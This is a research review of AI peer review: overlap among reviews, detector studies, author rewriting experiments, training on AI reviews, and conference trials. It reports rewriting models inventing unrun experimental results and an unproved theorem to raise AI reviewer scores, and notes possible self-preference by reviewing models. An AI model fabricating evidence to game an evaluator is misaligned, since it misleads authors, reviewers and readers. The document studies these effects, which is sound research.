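The first AI reviewer can also add new criticisms. Among the AI criticisms, 26.0% were ones that no human reviewer had raised. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same as for the rest, but they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% compared with 63.5%).

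An all-AI panel would give authors quite different advice from a human one. The three models together commented on the same part of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46.3% of them.

### Rising overlap at conferences

Kim and colleagues generated their AI reviews for an experiment, but Gusev looked for the same effect in reviews that people had submitted to conferences and journals. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, listed the problems in each review and grouped those that the same fix could address.

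At ICLR, average critique overlap stayed between 8.9% and 10.8% from 2020 to 2025. It was 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. The 2026 and 2027 figures are the most comparable, since both come from reviews collected during the discussion phase, while earlier figures come from final reviews. Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025, and among accepted papers at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026.

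Each paper lost fewer distinct criticisms than the near-doubling at ICLR suggests. In 2026, a third review added an average of 6.12 problems that the first two had not raised. In 2027, it added 5.46, or 11% fewer. Three reviews together listed 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9, although the average review was no shorter.

The measurement seems sound enough to show that overlap rose. Three other models repeated the whole procedure on a smaller sample and found increases of 7.9 to 9.6 points. When Gusev mixed reviews of unrelated papers, overlap was 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027, so Luna had not simply become more likely to match any two problems. However, people checked only the lists of problems. Other models checked the grouping, and they could share Luna's mistakes about which problems are the same.

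A change in the review form could also explain part of the rise. The 2027 form asked for "critical weaknesses", while the previous one asked for "weaknesses", and the new wording may have encouraged reviewers to concentrate on the same main faults. Gusev's checks do not isolate this effect. Reviewers did not list fewer problems per review, but they may have chosen different ones.

### The flagged-pair comparison

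To see whether AI use was connected with the repetition, Gusev used the detector MELD, which flags both generated reviews and many that a model only polished. The raw figures for ICLR show a strong association:

| Year | Overlap, neither review flagged | One flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| 2026 | 10.8% | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| 2027 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 27.5% |

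These pairs come from different papers, though. A paper with one glaring fault will produce overlapping reviews whoever writes them, and such papers might also attract more AI use. Gusev therefore compared pairs within the same paper. Suppose MELD flags reviews A and B of a paper but not C and D:

gap for this paper = overlap of A and B − overlap of C and D

The average gap was 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 5.1). It was 4.7 points at NeurIPS and 4.0 at ICML. This method requires at least four reviews per paper. A regression that also included papers with three reviews gave a gap of 7.7 points at ICLR in 2026–2027.

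Luna might judge problems to be more alike when the prose is similar. To test this, Gusev had Luna rewrite pairs of human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping the points they made. Polishing the reviews raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

MELD might also tend to flag reviewers who make conventional criticisms, whether or not they use AI. If so, the gap should have existed before ChatGPT. Gusev treated the 45% of ICLR 2020–2023 reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged. The gap was −3.3 points in 2020 and close to zero in 2023. With a second detector, GigaCheck, the gaps were 2.2 and 5.4 points in the two recent ICLR periods, so the result doesn't depend on MELD alone.

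Among pairs with the same list lengths, two flagged reviews of a 2026 or 2027 paper shared 0.42 more problems than two unflagged ones. So the greater overlap is also not just a result of shorter lists, which raise overlap even when the number of shared problems stays the same.

The journals show a similar pattern. Overlap in 2026 was 5.8 points above its 2019–2023 average at F1000 and its sister platforms, and 2.5 points above at PLOS. Across five groups of journals, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 5.4 points more than two unflagged ones. This difference was clear at F1000, PLOS and the geoscience publisher Copernicus, but not at *BMC Medicine* or SciPost.

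None of this establishes that AI use caused the repetition. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time or working outside their specialism may be more likely both to use a model and to raise only obvious problems. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to limited use, which would help answer the question, but the public records don't show which rule applied to which review.

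Overlap also rose in papers where MELD flagged no reviews, from 10.3% in 2026 to 14.3% in 2027. Gusev suggests that some reviewers may have taken criticisms from a model and written them in their own words, which no text detector could pick up. The change in the form is at least as plausible an explanation for these papers.

### What reviews discuss

Reviewers also raise different subjects now. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, and complaints about typing errors from 6% to 1%. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and those about statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. Gusev also cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews mentioned originality less often.

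Some of these changes may reflect better papers, since authors who polish their text with a model leave fewer typos for reviewers to criticise. Less attention to originality would be more worrying, because neither error checks nor extra experiments can show whether an idea is new.

Reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* changed in a different direction. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual interests. As the share of AI text went from none to all, attention to theory rose by 0.25 standard deviations and attention to data fell by 0.28. Attention to clarity, contribution and empirical methods showed no clear change. AI use therefore doesn't push every field towards the same subjects, even if it reduces variety within a field.

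The researchers also plotted each review by its mix of topics. Reviews with at least 70% AI text covered a smaller area of the plot than reviews with none, even when the researchers compared 118 of each. This is evidence that the reviews with more AI text covered a narrower range of topics across the journal as a whole, but it doesn't show that two reviewers of the same manuscript repeated each other.

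Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions, and they think editors were probably ignoring them. They estimate that replacing wholly human reviews with wholly AI ones raised the chance of rejection by 3 percentage points, but the 95% interval of roughly −9 to +15 is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

AI reviewers also focus on different parts of a paper than human reviewers do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four recent GPT and Claude models review papers with long appendices, which hold proofs, extra experiments and technical details that don't fit within the page limit. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62.0% of the weaknesses the models raised involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024. In submitted reviews, the share rose from 11.3% at ICLR 2026 to 27.6%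 at ICLR 2027, possibly because reviewers are now passing on criticisms from AI models.

The 62.0% includes any weakness based even partly on evidence from the appendix. Only 14.2% of the weaknesses the models raised were based on the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% of those people raised. The AI-reviewed papers also had appendices of at least 15 pages, compared with at least 10 for the human-reviewed papers, so the models may have had more appendix to criticise.

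Ghosh and colleagues call this a bias, but reading the appendix is partly a virtue, because a mistake in a proof matters wherever it appears. It is more troubling that the models almost never challenged the authors' opening argument for why their problem matters, while human reviewers often did. Adding more AI reviewers would do little to fill that gap if they all accept the authors' account of what is worth studying.

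### Attempts to restore variety

In the study by Kim and colleagues, reviews from three companies' models did not vary much. Some developers have instead tried to build variety into a single system. *SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several agents divide the work. One writes a history of the submitted paper's subfield, another searches for competing methods that the paper left out, and others ask and answer sceptical questions about its novelty and soundness. A final agent turns the results into a review.

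To measure variety, the researchers had each system review the same paper three times and calculated a diversity score:

diversity = 1 − average text similarity between the reviews

ScholarPeer scored 0.31, while human reviewers scored 0.43. The other AI systems scored from 0.01 to 0.26, and the lowest scores came from models specially trained on past reviews. A single agent using the same Gemini model and web search scored 0.25, so ScholarPeer closed about a third of the gap between that agent and human reviewers.

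This is encouraging, but like any measure of text similarity, the score could rise because the system organised its reviews differently or cited different papers while making the same objections. Goyal and colleagues suggest that separate runs follow different paths through the literature, which could plausibly produce real variety. They could test this by counting the problems the three reviews share and having experts check the ones that appear only once.

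The poor results of the specially trained models raise a further concern, because future AI reviewers may learn from reviews that earlier ones wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) tested the effects of such training over two rounds with one family of models. Training on AI-generated reviews narrowed the spread of the models' ratings and made their reviews more alike, both for the same paper and across papers. Models that had already learned from AI reviews were more susceptible to these effects when trained on such reviews again.

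The same researchers built TrustReviewer, a system trained once on a curated set of official conference reviews. Its recommendations agreed well with the official ones, and its judgements stayed relatively varied. Curating the training data may become harder as more official reviews contain AI text. The researchers also caution that their measure of variety may partly reflect style, and that more varied reviews are not necessarily better.

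### Whether reviewers are finding the same real flaws

A natural defence of AI reviewers is that good reviewers ought to agree. If a paper has five serious flaws and two reviewers each find all five, their overlap is 100% and nothing has gone wrong. Even reviewers who work independently will overlap more as they improve. Suppose each has the same chance of finding any given flaw:

expected overlap ≈ chance that one reviewer finds a flaw

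If two reviewers work independently and each finds 30% of a paper's flaws, each will find about 30% of the flaws the other found. If each finds 80%, that overlap rises to about 80%. High overlap alone therefore doesn't prove shared bias, and human reviewers may overlap little partly because each misses many flaws.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results support this defence. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of all human criticisms but 36.3% of the fully positive ones. AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made were more often highly significant than those no human had made, so agreement was partly a sign of importance.

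But the same study suggests that the AI reviewers also had blind spots in common. If each model independently had a 36.3% chance of raising any fully positive human criticism, three models together would raise:

1 − (1 − 0.363)³ = 74%

The three AI reviewers actually raised 59.2% (95% confidence interval 50.2% to 69.1%), about what two independent reviewers would have raised. Shared training may not be the only cause of this shortfall, because some flaws are harder to find than others, which would produce a shortfall for human reviewers too. Kim and colleagues report no equivalent figure for three human reviewers.

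The models missed so much partly because they were limited to five criticisms. On a benchmark based on the same papers, GPT-5.4 found 26.6% of the good human criticisms with that limit and 42.3% when the limit was raised to 15, and another model judged that quality did not fall. A conference might gain more by asking one AI reviewer for a longer list than by collecting several short ones, as long as someone checks the extra criticisms.

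The rise in overlap at ICLR is harder to interpret, because panels could have listed fewer different problems and still become more useful if reviewers had replaced trivial complaints with serious ones. Overlap still rose from 11.9% to 21.9% when criticisms about clarity, novelty and reproducibility were excluded, so the rise was not limited to those subjects. But Gusev did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or important, so the data can't show whether authors lost useful criticism.

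## How authors and later models adapt to AI reviewers

Authors can respond to what AI reviewers reward, and developers can train new reviewers on the reviews that result. Together these responses could form a loop:

1. AI reviewers give higher scores to papers with certain features.
2. Authors, or the models they write with, add those features.
3. Papers become more alike.
4. Developers train new AI reviewers on reviews of those papers, and the new reviewers judge more narrowly.

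Some evidence already supports the first step. Li and colleagues, for example, found that their AI reviewer scored human-written papers higher after a model had polished them. Researchers have tested parts of the other steps separately, but nobody has yet observed the whole loop at a real conference.

### Rewriting a paper to suit its reviewer

Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. An AI reviewer assessed 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and a language model then received each review and rewrote the paper. The experiment covered every combination of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 conditions. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

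Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when either of two GPT models rewrote the papers, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But the GPT reviewers may respond more to rewriting by any model, and testing for self-preference would require Claude to rewrite the papers too.

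The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average text similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. Baumann and colleagues call this a large effect, but their effect size of 1.02 compares the average change with how much the change varied between pairs. It implies that about 85% of pairs became more similar, not that the increase was large. Baumann and colleagues also report 6,903 pairs, although 60 papers form only 1,770, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

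If one model rewrites 60 papers, they will probably become more alike because they share its phrasing, whatever the reviewer prefers. To separate this effect from that of the reviewer's preferences, researchers could have the same model rewrite the papers without seeing a review, and check whether they converge less.

### Better writing or a biased reviewer

One could argue that clearer papers deserve higher scores. Baumann and colleagues respond that nobody checks these automated rewrites, that authors remain responsible for any errors, and that papers would still become more uniform. These are good reasons to object to automated rewriting, but they don't show that the higher scores were undeserved.

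Their better evidence is an analysis of how the wording changed. On average, the rewriting model added 52.4 hedging words ("may", "suggests") to a paper and removed 29.4, so it added 78% more than it removed. It also added 33.5 words of emphasis ("strong", "robust") and removed 23.0, or 45% more added than removed. These percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were, because the net increase was only about 23 hedging words and 10 emphatic ones per paper. We also can't tell from these counts whether the added words raised the score.

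Baumann and colleagues also read five rewrites whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were to style, but one rewrite added results from an experiment nobody had run, and another added a theorem without a proof. Part of the gain may therefore come from false evidence that the reviewer couldn't check, rather than from better writing or a stylistic bias.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) criticise the experiment for not restricting the model to cosmetic edits. They ran a stricter version on 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language-technology conferences. A Qwen model reviewed and edited each paper ten times, while a separate check blocked edits of the wrong type. They also had the model review unedited papers again to see how often scores changed by chance.

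| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 22% |
| No explicit limit | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing had a small but real effect. Hatzel and colleagues also tested instructions with no explicit limit, adapted from Baumann and colleagues, but these had no significant effect at the strict threshold of 0.001 (p = 0.012). Allowing the model to invent results helped surprisingly little, perhaps because it rarely did so. These results suggest that authors can't count on a large gain from surface edits, at least with this model.

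People often like AI revisions too. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repeatedly revises a paper's presentation and keeps the version that scores best on criteria chosen to predict citations. Its instructions forbid changes to experimental results, and the software blocks edits to tables. Researchers and engineers who had or were working towards machine-learning PhDs compared 364 original papers with their revisions without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 79% of cases.

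This is the best evidence that AI rewriting can improve a paper for human readers. However, it doesn't show how many points the improvement is worth, and Zhao and colleagues can't rule out that the system subtly changed some claims. They also used a different rewriting method from Baumann and colleagues, whose rewrites may therefore not have been as good.

Complex writing has also become a less reliable sign of good research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was associated with greater publication success in human-written manuscripts but less in AI-assisted ones. An AI reviewer that learned from older papers to treat complex writing as a sign of careful work could now favour weaker papers.

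To measure the bias directly, experts could score the original and rewritten versions on the reviewer's scale, without knowing which they had:

unexplained gain = AI reviewer's gain − human reviewers' gain

If human reviewers raised their scores by 0.30 points and the AI reviewer raised its score by 0.45, only 0.15 points of the AI reviewer's increase would need another explanation. Each human reviewer should see only one version of a paper, and someone should check the rewrites for invented content, since human reviewers could miss it too.

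Sixty papers would be too few. If reviewers varied as much as they did at NeurIPS in 2014, the difference between two people's scores for the same paper would have a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.24 + 1.27)) = 1.74. With one human score per version, the average gain in human scores would have a margin of error of about ±0.44 points for 60 papers and ±0.15 for 500.

### Defensive writing

Authors may unintentionally write what AI reviewers reward, because their writing tools produce text that guards against criticism. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT. They define defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim when nothing in the material given to the writer supports doing so.

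When the researchers asked for paragraphs that would hold up under peer review, GPT-5.5 and later GPT versions added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the originals had. GPT-6 Astra added the most. In paragraphs that analysed results, it wrote 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all paragraphs, it weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. In one case, the authors had confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, but Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

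Models added almost no qualifications when asked only to polish the text, and added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review still brought Astra to about 80% of its level under the peer-review request, so anticipating a reviewer is not the only reason models add qualifications.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of rewrites, most of them by Astra, against the full papers. Of 48 claims that Astra had changed, they agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Of 60 added qualifications, they agreed that only 16 were warranted, while 36 gave a careful reader no new information and three were wrong.

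AI reviewers rewarded these qualifications. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored paragraphs that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns 0.69 to 1.29 points higher out of ten than paragraphs the same model had only polished. To isolate the cause, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points and soundness scores by 1.12. Scores fell more when the deletions were longer, so some of the drop may be due to lost content.

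The reviewers may have been right, given that they saw one paragraph at a time and had to judge whether its claims matched the evidence in it. A caveat that repeats another part of the paper could have looked useful to them. An AI reviewer with the whole paper might reward such a caveat less.

Four senior PhD students found the same kind of rewrite harder to read than a polished version, rating its ease of reading 5.05 out of seven, compared with 5.75 for the polished version. They also thought the authors sounded less certain (3.38 out of five, compared with 4.35). This suggests that AI reviewers and people respond differently, but the students rated the reading experience and did not judge scientific quality. A paragraph can be harder to read and still be more accurate.

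*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference. A model rewrote 504 ICLR papers in more confident or more hesitant language, and all six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. The hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. AI reviewers may penalise vague doubt throughout a paper but reward explicit limits on particular claims. If so, authors could benefit from stating their results boldly and then listing what those results don't show.

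### Training AI reviewers on AI-generated reviews

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* tested the last step of the loop. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023. This reviewer then reviewed ICLR 2024 papers. The researchers created its successors by further training copies of it on equal numbers of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were AI-generated and the rest official. All the successors reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had been used in training.

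They measured the variety of ratings with entropy, which is higher when a reviewer uses more of the scale more evenly. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each rating:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For the variety of text, they used the average distance (1 minus text similarity) between three reviews of a paper by the same model.

| AI-generated share of 2024 training reviews | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 6 | Entropy | Distance between reviews of a paper |
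|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 43.3% | 2.14 | 0.153 |
| 100% | 11.2% | 40.0% | 2.18 | 0.142 |

An entropy of 2.31 is equivalent to using 2^2.31 = 5.0 ratings equally often, and 2.18 is equivalent to 4.5. The change in text was also modest. Similarity between reviews of the same paper rose by 2%, from 0.841 to 0.858. The researchers say the reviews became about 11% more similar, but that figure is the fall in the distance between them. Reviews of different papers became about 5% less spread out.

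More worryingly, the model trained only on AI-generated 2024 reviews was more lenient towards weak papers. When the official rating was 3, it gave a 3 in 21.8% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the model trained only on official reviews. It gave a 5 or 6 in 68.5% of cases, compared with 54.7%. Training on AI-generated reviews could therefore worsen the leniency towards weak papers that other studies have found in AI reviewers.

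The researchers compared successors of the 33% and 0% models after a further round of training. The two groups wrote about equally varied reviews of the same paper when that round used only official reviews. When it included AI-generated reviews, the distance between reviews was 3.0% to 7.9% smaller for successors of the 33% model. Returning to official reviews seems to restore much of the lost variety.

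The researchers also tried to restore variety without retraining the model. They compared its internal activity on official reviews and on its own reviews of 500 papers, then added the average difference to its activity as it wrote new reviews. This recovered about 13% of the lost entropy and 19% of the lost spread across papers. But reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132.

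These results come from one family of models, one conference and two rounds of training on AI-generated reviews. The effect on a large commercial model could be much smaller, because it learns from far more varied data, of which reviews are a tiny part. The researchers also cite earlier work on other kinds of text, in which keeping real data alongside generated data sometimes prevented this kind of decline.

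### Whether the steps connect in practice

Scientific writing has changed since ChatGPT appeared. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined more than 600,000 abstracts and found that longer words had become more common and readability scores had fallen. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted publications from other countries have moved closer to American scientific writing, though only by 0.2% to 0.5% in the four broad fields with reported figures. Neither result shows that AI reviewers caused the change, because authors who use the same few models to improve their English would produce it even if every reviewer were human.

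Later models could also learn from AI-generated reviews, which are already public. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026 gave an average rating of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews, and mentioned different strengths and weaknesses. But a developer might not train on public reviews, or might filter out the AI-generated ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records. They found strong evidence that AI has increased the production of papers and reviews and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less evidence of long-run feedback. They argue that to demonstrate such feedback, researchers would have to trace particular papers or reviews into a later system and show that they changed its behaviour.

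Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, used game theory to ask when a loop of this kind would sustain itself. In their model, authors either aim for acceptance or do exploratory research, and reviewers either rely on superficial signs of quality or check carefully. If x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y is the share of superficial reviews, then:

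author's advantage from aiming for acceptance = α + βy

reviewer's advantage from superficial review = γ + κx

Here β measures how much superficial reviewing favours papers written for acceptance, and κ measures how much such papers add to reviewers' workload. Suppose α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5. Authors then gain from aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviewers are superficial (y > 0.4), and reviewers gain from superficial review once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance (x > 0.6). With these values, both shares fall towards zero if they start at 20%, but rise towards 100% if they start at 80%.

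In the second situation, an author who switches alone gets superficial reviewers, and a reviewer who switches alone faces a heavy workload. A small reform could therefore fail, while temporary support for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it got enough people to switch at once. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning rather than a forecast. Their numerical examples use illustrative values, and whether a real conference could get stuck depends on β and κ, which would have to be estimated from data.

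Developers can also train reviewers not to favour AI-written papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an AI system improved writing agents and their reviewers together. One reviewer initially accepted AI-generated papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The system then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-generated papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 29–31% of AI-generated papers and 32% of the papers in a test set, where its verdicts were 80% accurate.

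Acceptance rates were equal, but nearly all the reviewer's errors were wrongful rejections. It accepted only 32% of the test set, with 80% accuracy, when half should have been accepted. The researchers describe it as harsh specifically on AI-generated text, which could also disadvantage authors who did their own research and used a model only to polish the English.

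## What conference trials and blind comparisons found

Several conferences have tried AI reviewers, or rules about using them, on real submissions, and two Harvard researchers have compared AI reviews with reviews by paid experts. The results include some of the strongest evidence in favour of AI reviews, but they reveal less about self-preference and homogenised judgement, because most concern how useful people found a review or whether average scores changed. An AI reviewer could write useful reviews without changing the average score and still favour some papers over others or make the same criticisms of thousands of them.

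### An AI review for every AAAI paper

The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. The AI review was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first of two rounds. It gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. The system finished all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

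GPT-5 did the reviewing in stages. The software first converted each PDF into text, because the model had misread equations and tables in early tests. Separate prompts then had GPT-5 examine five aspects of the paper:

- its story, meaning the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim
- its presentation
- its evaluations, such as the choice of baselines and datasets
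- the correctness of its equations, proofs and algorithms
- its significance compared with published work

GPT-5 could run Python code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when assessing significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A smaller model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The organisers checked 1,356 citations from 100 of the reviews and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

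Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the reviews changed any decisions. The AI reviews gave no scores, which removed the most direct way for self-preference to affect a paper, although a warm or harsh review could still sway a committee member. Using one model also exposed every paper to the same blind spots. The human reviews limited that risk, and the pilot's arrangement of one AI reviewer on a mostly human panel looked best in the earlier calculations of shared error.

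### What AAAI participants thought

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

Respondents rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (+0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (+0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (+0.54) and the research design (+0.49). AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

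Many committee members thought AI and human reviewers noticed different things. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

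These ratings are good evidence that many participants valued the AI reviews, but respondents chose to take part and knew which review was AI-generated. People enthusiastic about AI reviews may have been more likely to respond, and 57.8% of respondents had expected the AI reviews to be useful. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, so these cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

Authors may also have preferred the AI reviews because those reviews gave no scores. Authors whose papers were rejected could blame the human reviewers' scores and couldn't blame an AI review that had made no recommendation. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so resentment can't explain the whole preference.

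Another problem is that the overall figures pool authors and committee members in very different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 0.5, whoever had written it:

average for AI reviews = 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.36

average for human reviews = 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.17

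AI reviews would appear to be 0.18 points better even though nobody preferred them. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found larger differences among authors, so pooling the groups did not create the preference, but it does make the size of the overall differences hard to interpret.

### Errors planted in AAAI papers

To test the system on known flaws, the organisers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. A language model judged whether each review identified the planted error.

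| Type of error | Number planted | Found by single prompt | Found by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

Splitting the work into stages clearly helped, but the final review omitted some of the errors the system had found. The stage devoted to significance identified 53.2% of the significance errors, and the final review mentioned only 44.8%.

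Two people checked a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were problems a review ought to mention. The 22 included six of the seven correctness errors but only three of the seven significance errors, so the low detection rate for significance errors may partly reflect sensible decisions to ignore trivial changes.

Models from one company both planted the errors and searched for them, which could raise the detection rates if GPT models tend to generate and detect similar flaws. This should affect the comparison between the two systems less. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms or include human reviewers. In an earlier conference experiment that Kim and colleagues cite in their ICML study, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

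### AI feedback and AI-assisted reviews at ICLR

ICLR 2025 used a model to improve human reviews rather than to write reviews. In a trial of more than 20,000 reviews, the organisers randomly chose which would receive automated feedback. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, reviewers who revised after feedback produced longer reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. In later surveys and interviews, reviewers welcomed the efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

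Length may explain some of the improvement. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

AI feedback on a reviewer's finished draft should protect independence better than an AI-generated review, because the reviewer has already formed an opinion. Reviews could still become more alike if the same model suggests the same kinds of points to every reviewer. The reported results cover revisions, length and informativeness, which would not show whether reviews had become more alike. Researchers could test this by measuring how much critiques overlap among reviewers who received feedback and comparing that with the overlap among those who did not.

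Li, who is otherwise sceptical of AI reviews, suggests that journals adopt this kind of feedback. For example, journals could tell reviewers that their text appears to be AI-generated, which Li expects would discourage most from submitting raw model output.

An earlier study of ICLR, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) by Russo Latona and colleagues, linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and higher acceptance rates. It was retrospective, so the reviewers had chosen whether to use a model. Those who did might have been more generous anyway, or less familiar with the subject and so less willing to reject. Sharma and colleagues later found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers about a quarter of a point higher, but that finding has the same weakness.

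### A randomised ban at ICML

ICML 2026 dealt with that problem by assigning one of two rules at random. One rule banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use one to understand the paper and related work or to polish their text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

The organisers first asked authors and reviewers which rule they would accept. Authors of 29.4% of main-track papers insisted on the ban. From the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban and left the rest under limited use. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in the outcomes:

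| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of reviews | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

This comparison somewhat understates the difference between the rules, because papers under limited use could also have reviewers under the ban. A second randomisation avoided this by assigning rules to reviewers willing to follow either. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, reviewers allowed limited use gave scores 0.002 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to +0.071).

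Area chairs saw little difference in quality either. In the first comparison, they rated reviews written under limited use very slightly higher, and about half of the advantage disappeared after accounting for length. In the second, they rated the two groups the same. Yet 76.2% of the surveyed reviewers who had used a model said it had improved their reviews. These reviewers may have noticed benefits that area chairs can't see, such as a better understanding of the paper, or they may have overestimated the help they got.

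### Why the ICML result is not a verdict on AI reviewers

The trial measured the effect of two rules, neither of which allowed a model to judge papers. Many reviewers broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% of those allowed limited use. Of the limited-use group, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use and 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, though some reviewers may have done both. The limited-use rule did not mention checking correctness, which can easily amount to judging the paper.

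The effect of the rule depends both on how many reviews it changed and on how much it changed them:

effect of the rule = share of reviews changed × effect on each changed review

If the survey is accurate, the rule changed whether reviewers used a model at all in about 69% of reviews (91.5% − 22.5%). Dividing the confidence interval by 0.69 gives an effect of between −0.10 and +0.10 points per affected review. This is fairly strong evidence that light use, mostly for polishing and comprehension, barely changes the average score.

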